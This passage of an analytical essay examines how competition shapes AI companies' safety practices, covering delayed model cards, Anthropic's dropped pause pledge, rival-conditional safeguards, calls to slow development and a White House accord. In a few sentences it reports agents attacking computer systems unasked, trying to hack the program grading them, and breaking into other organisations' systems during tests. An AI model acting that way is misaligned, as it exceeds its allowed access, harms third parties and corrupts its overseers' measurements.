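Companies have also released models before the documents that describe their risks, known as model cards or system cards. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its card about three weeks later. It said that the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April with no system card because it did not consider it a frontier model. Both companies justified the missing cards with labels they had chosen themselves. Elon Musk's xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published its card in August. When a card is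 late, outsiders can't question the tests until the public is already using the model, though the delay doesn't prove that the tests were late or poor.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. According to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, it was the company's first model to trigger ASL-3, a stricter set of protections against misuse and theft, after evaluators found that it might help novices build bioweapons. About a week before the release, Anthropic had narrowed ASL-3 so that it no longer required security against sophisticated insiders. The timing suggests that Anthropic adjusted the standard to what it could meet by the launch. It might have done the same without rivals, since protecting a model from a company's own engineers is hard no matter how much time the company has.

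Companies have also resisted longer government reviews. A draft executive order from May 2026 would have given US officials 90 days to examine new frontier models. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026), President Trump put off signing it after the industry objected, and the final order allows 30 days. The companies may have worried about foreign rivals or lost sales. Fear of falling behind another American company doesn't fully explain their objections, because a longer review would have delayed all the leading American developers.

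Reviews can also favour some competitors. In August the White House went through its method for evaluating models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, but did not publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reported that critics worried this secrecy could give some companies a head start.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

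In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, to say that it may relax its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised that it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 has a looser condition, under which the company's adoption of its own protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

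A reasonable argument for such clauses is that dropping safeguards does little extra harm when a rival offers an equally capable model without them. Suppose people make 100 attempts to get dangerous help from a company's model, and its safeguards stop 90 of them. If no rival has a comparable model, dropping the safeguards lets 90 more attempts succeed. If a rival has an equally capable model with no safeguards, most of the people the company turns away will go there instead.

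But every company can reason this way. Once one has released an unprotected model, a second and then a third can drop their safeguards with little extra harm to the world. No company can undo the damage alone, because restoring its own safeguards would also change very little. As in the two-firm example with a 60 percent chance of failure, the industry is stable when every company is careful and also when every company is careless. A mistaken belief about one rival could be enough to shift it from careful to careless. OpenAI's promise to announce any change helps a little, because the rival would have a chance to correct the mistake.

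### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined levels of AI capability and the protections each would require, and the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put those protections in place in time. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

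Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. The company attributed the change to a collective action problem, or social dilemma, because the total risk depends on every developer. It argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported.

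The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do:

| If AI systems can | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
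| Help expert-backed teams make new weapons far deadlier than COVID-19 | Extend protections of that strength to more uses, and advise policymakers | Make the same argument for expert teams, probably with security against well-resourced thieves |
| Compress two years of AI progress into one | Attempt ambitious security projects, log all critical development work, and publish risk reports with outside review | Make a strong argument that neither users, nor employees, nor the AI systems themselves will cause a catastrophe |

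Anthropic also promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and a "roadmap" of safety goals that it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. It committed to following the industry-wide recommendations if it can be confident that other relevant developers follow them too.

Even the old pledge had an exception, which in 2023 covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund note that the second version also let Anthropic lower its protections if a rival reached the same danger level without equivalent ones. The policy's starting point has therefore changed more than its principle. Anthropic used to begin with strong future protections that it could weaken if rivals didn't match them, whereas now it begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen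 theirs or if it has a clear lead.

This would matter a great deal if several companies adopted the same rule. Two companies that both start with strong protections, or both with weak ones, will stay there if each waits for the other to change first. In the evolutionary model, two Conditionally Safe developers start with Safe and keep choosing it, while two of the developers that Fernández Domingos and Han added, who start with Unsafe and then copy their rival, never switch to Safe. Anthropic's rule is slightly less passive than theirs, because the company also promised to make a significant effort to match any rival's more effective safeguards if the cost is similar.

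The change had other reasons besides rivalry. Under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, because admitting it could trigger very expensive protections or a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, also argued that the highest standard of security against theft isn't yet achievable. A company without competitors would face both problems too, though a pause would harm it much less.

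Critics objected mainly that Anthropic had broken a promise. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones, but concedes that people could easily have thought it had bound itself. In the discussion below it, one reader quoted an earlier description of such commitments, under which a company would delay AI development "if needed". The reader thought it would be odd if this had meant, without saying so, "unless other groups are not also delaying".

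Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks after its policy update, and that other companies will use the update as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. They think that if Anthropic blames a collective action problem, it should campaign harder for regulation. They also think it could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of safety staff. They still came to view the update more favourably than they had at first, because they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep.

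Anthropic dropped the pledge before ever having to pause under it. The episode is good evidence that the prospect of competition can weaken a company's promises, but it doesn't show that Anthropic has released a model it would otherwise have held back. By the end of May, Anthropic had revised the policy three more times, according to its list of versions.

### Would they stop if everyone else did?

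In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Hassabis answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that he would prefer that and that it would be better for the world, but that an enforceable agreement to slow down would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh take these answers as a sign that each company would slow down only if the others did.

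If so, the companies are in a race where the main problem is trust. But they risked little by giving such answers, because nobody expected every competitor to pause. In the opening example with a 40 percent chance of failure, a firm gains by cutting corners even if its rival is careful, but it still wants its rival to believe that it would be careful too. It would therefore give the same public answer as a firm that meant it.

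In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on companies to slow the improvement of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. One reason was that AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors. The other was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei proposed that companies first give outside evaluators the same access as employees, then that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and finally that governments seek an agreement with authoritarian countries such as China. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

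OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry should slow down and said OpenAI would let in evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk also supported the idea, but thought research was unlikely to slow and suggested that companies could delay releasing new capabilities to the public instead. This would probably be much less safe than slowing research. By August, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed that models had broken into other organisations' systems during safety tests, and delaying public release would not have prevented these break-ins.

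Karpf (2026) was skeptical of the proposal in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointing out that Anthropic was leading the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leader may well favor a rule that slows everyone down, since it helps preserve the lead. Altman's support counts somewhat against this explanation because OpenAI was Anthropic's main rival, although a company in second place also benefits if the companies behind it can't catch up.

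Governments were less willing to slow down. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", while the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development. The United States and China would therefore still distrust each other even if the American companies trusted each other completely.

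By November Amodei was asking for a law with speed limits, but not for a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and partly because people would lose its benefits. The first reason fits the answer in Davos, since a pause without China wouldn't include every competitor. The second would apply even to a universal pause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

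### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, about two weeks after Amodei's first essay, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose title uses the administration's new official name for AI. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

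In the one-page text, each company commits to four layers of controls and audits:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and makes sure that they don't hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the same things.
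4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. They accepted that turning the four layers into law "over time" might make sense, but the accord contains no penalties and no limit on how fast anyone develops AI, so Gan expects it not to slow the race. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg called the accord "a significant positive step".

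Audits could still help if they stop companies from skipping tests. But each company chooses its own auditor, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no single testing method. The auditor reports to the company's board, and nobody has to publish the results. A company therefore cannot reliably tell whether its rivals are keeping their word, whereas vaccine makers could under their 2020 pledge.

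Amodei describes the accord as advocating steps similar to using embedded evaluators. The resemblance is loose, because an auditor who visits once a year could satisfy the accord's text. Yearly visits would not help much with an agreement on speed. An embedded evaluator would, because someone with an employee's access could see a training project as it happens.

### Is AI development a race at all?

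In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh argue that describing AI development as a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing. It can make caution seem optional and discourage people from working with supposed opponents on shared risks. It can also start a real race by convincing each side that the other is already racing. They distinguish these dangers from those of the race itself and from the danger of somebody winning it and gaining too much power. They would prefer governments and researchers to present AI as a shared project for the common good.

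American politicians have used the idea of a race to argue against caution in AI development. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes a senator who used competition with China to argue against European-style rules, and a secretary of defense who said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment, meaning AI that doesn't reliably do what people intend. It is harder to tell whether the idea of a race changed their minds, since someone who already dislikes regulation will naturally use the most persuasive argument against it.

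Arbel and Tokson also think the description is wrong. AI has no finish line like the Moon landing, which ended the space race. Knowledge also spreads, so a leader that speeds up often helps its rivals speed up too. Google published the design behind modern language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first of its "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release proved that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their models on Claude's answers, a technique called distillation.

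Leads among the top developers also seem to be short. Arbel and Tokson say these developers change places on the leaderboards every month. They acknowledge that leads in stealth aircraft and advanced chipmaking machines have lasted for decades, but those depend on factories and practical skills that are much harder to copy than an idea. Alberto expects other companies to find it hard to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. Public releases also give an incomplete measure of leads, since a company may have a stronger model that it hasn't released. Still, a company that expects a rival to match its breakthrough in about four months isn't in a winner-take-all race like the one for a patent.

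AI development's lack of a finish line doesn't remove the conflict between speed and safety. Fudenberg and Koh's model has no finish line either, and its two firms still risk ruin for a larger share of the profit. A small lead can be worth a lot in a large market, and Karpf notes that Anthropic put its own potential market at $30 trillion.

How much a short lead discourages testing depends on how rivals catch up. Suppose a company expects to be three months ahead and considers testing its model for another month before release. If its rivals are making the same advance through their own research, they will arrive on the same date whatever it does, so the extra month shortens the lead to two months. If they can only copy the model after its release, they will also arrive a month later, and the lead will still be three months. When rivals rely on copying released models, testing before release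 therefore reduces a company's lead less than the usual race models imply. Anthropic and OpenAI, however, mostly face pressure from each other's independent research.

A lead could last if an AI system good enough at AI research helped build a better one, and so on, leaving everyone else further and further behind. Arbel and Tokson doubt this, because technologies usually bring diminishing returns and chips and electricity would still limit progress. They were writing in May, and by September Amodei thought the process had begun across the industry. If he is right, the four months that DeepSeek needed to match o1 may be a poor guide to how long future leads will last.

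### When safety pays

Competition can also push companies to take more care, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. This is plausible, since a few hundred researchers can matter a great deal to an AI company. But Amodei has an obvious interest in the story, names no practice that spread this way, and accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom.

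There are better-documented cases of companies copying each other's safety measures. Soon after Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, OpenAI made the same promise. Eleven companies adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic did, but it is less clear that they were copying it, because many had also promised governments at a 2024 summit in Seoul that they would publish one. In both cases, the companies copied a promise, and it takes much longer to see whether they follow through.

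Fear of being sued is another motive. Arbel and Tokson expect that without a sense of national emergency, companies would take time to test their systems "if only to avoid liability". The parents of a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT sued OpenAI in August 2025, and the company introduced parental controls the following month. Bad publicity may have mattered as much as the lawsuit. Liability works best when a victim can trace the harm to a particular product, and it would do little to deter a company from risking a catastrophe too large for it to pay for.

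Customers, too, may avoid AI systems that behave badly. Arbel and Tokson point out that users don't all choose the most capable system, because they also care about cost, speed and reliability. But even if the most successful companies' models scored best on a common set of safety tests, this wouldn't prove that customers had rewarded safety, because those companies may simply have more money and better researchers.

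Market pressure is also likely to improve some kinds of safety much more than others, and it is weakest where the harm falls on people other than the customer. Customers have reason to punish a company whose agent fakes its results, because that wastes their money, but they have little reason to ask how reliably the model would refuse to help a stranger build a weapon.

### No company without rivals

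Every company discussed here had several strong rivals throughout 2025 and 2026. When OpenAI shortened its tests, it was under pressure from Google and Anthropic, but it also had new testing tools, investors who wanted growth, and employees eager to see their work in use. These other factors might have led it to shorten the tests even without competitors.

The companies' own explanations don't establish whether competition made them move faster. A firm that wants to move faster for the money has a reason to blame its rivals, and Arbel and Tokson warn that the idea of a race can serve as "a convenient alibi". A firm can also have reasons to downplay competition. OpenAI attributed its shorter tests to better automation, which sounds more responsible than citing pressure from Google.

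It's unclear what a company without rivals would look like. It might develop AI much more slowly, as labs under a common rule do in Gan's model. But it might also have less money for safety research, no competitor's safeguards to copy, and customers who couldn't leave if its products were unreliable.

Researchers could partly measure how competition affects a company's caution by comparing the same company at different times. Anthropic has said that it would adopt stronger protections if it had a clear lead, so researchers could check whether its protections become stronger when its lead grows. If companies published when they started and finished testing each model, researchers could also check whether companies test for less time just after a rival's launch. The results would still be hard to interpret, because an unusually capable model takes longer to test and also puts its developer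 further ahead. Long tests and large leads would therefore tend to occur together even if rivals had no effect on how carefully companies worked.
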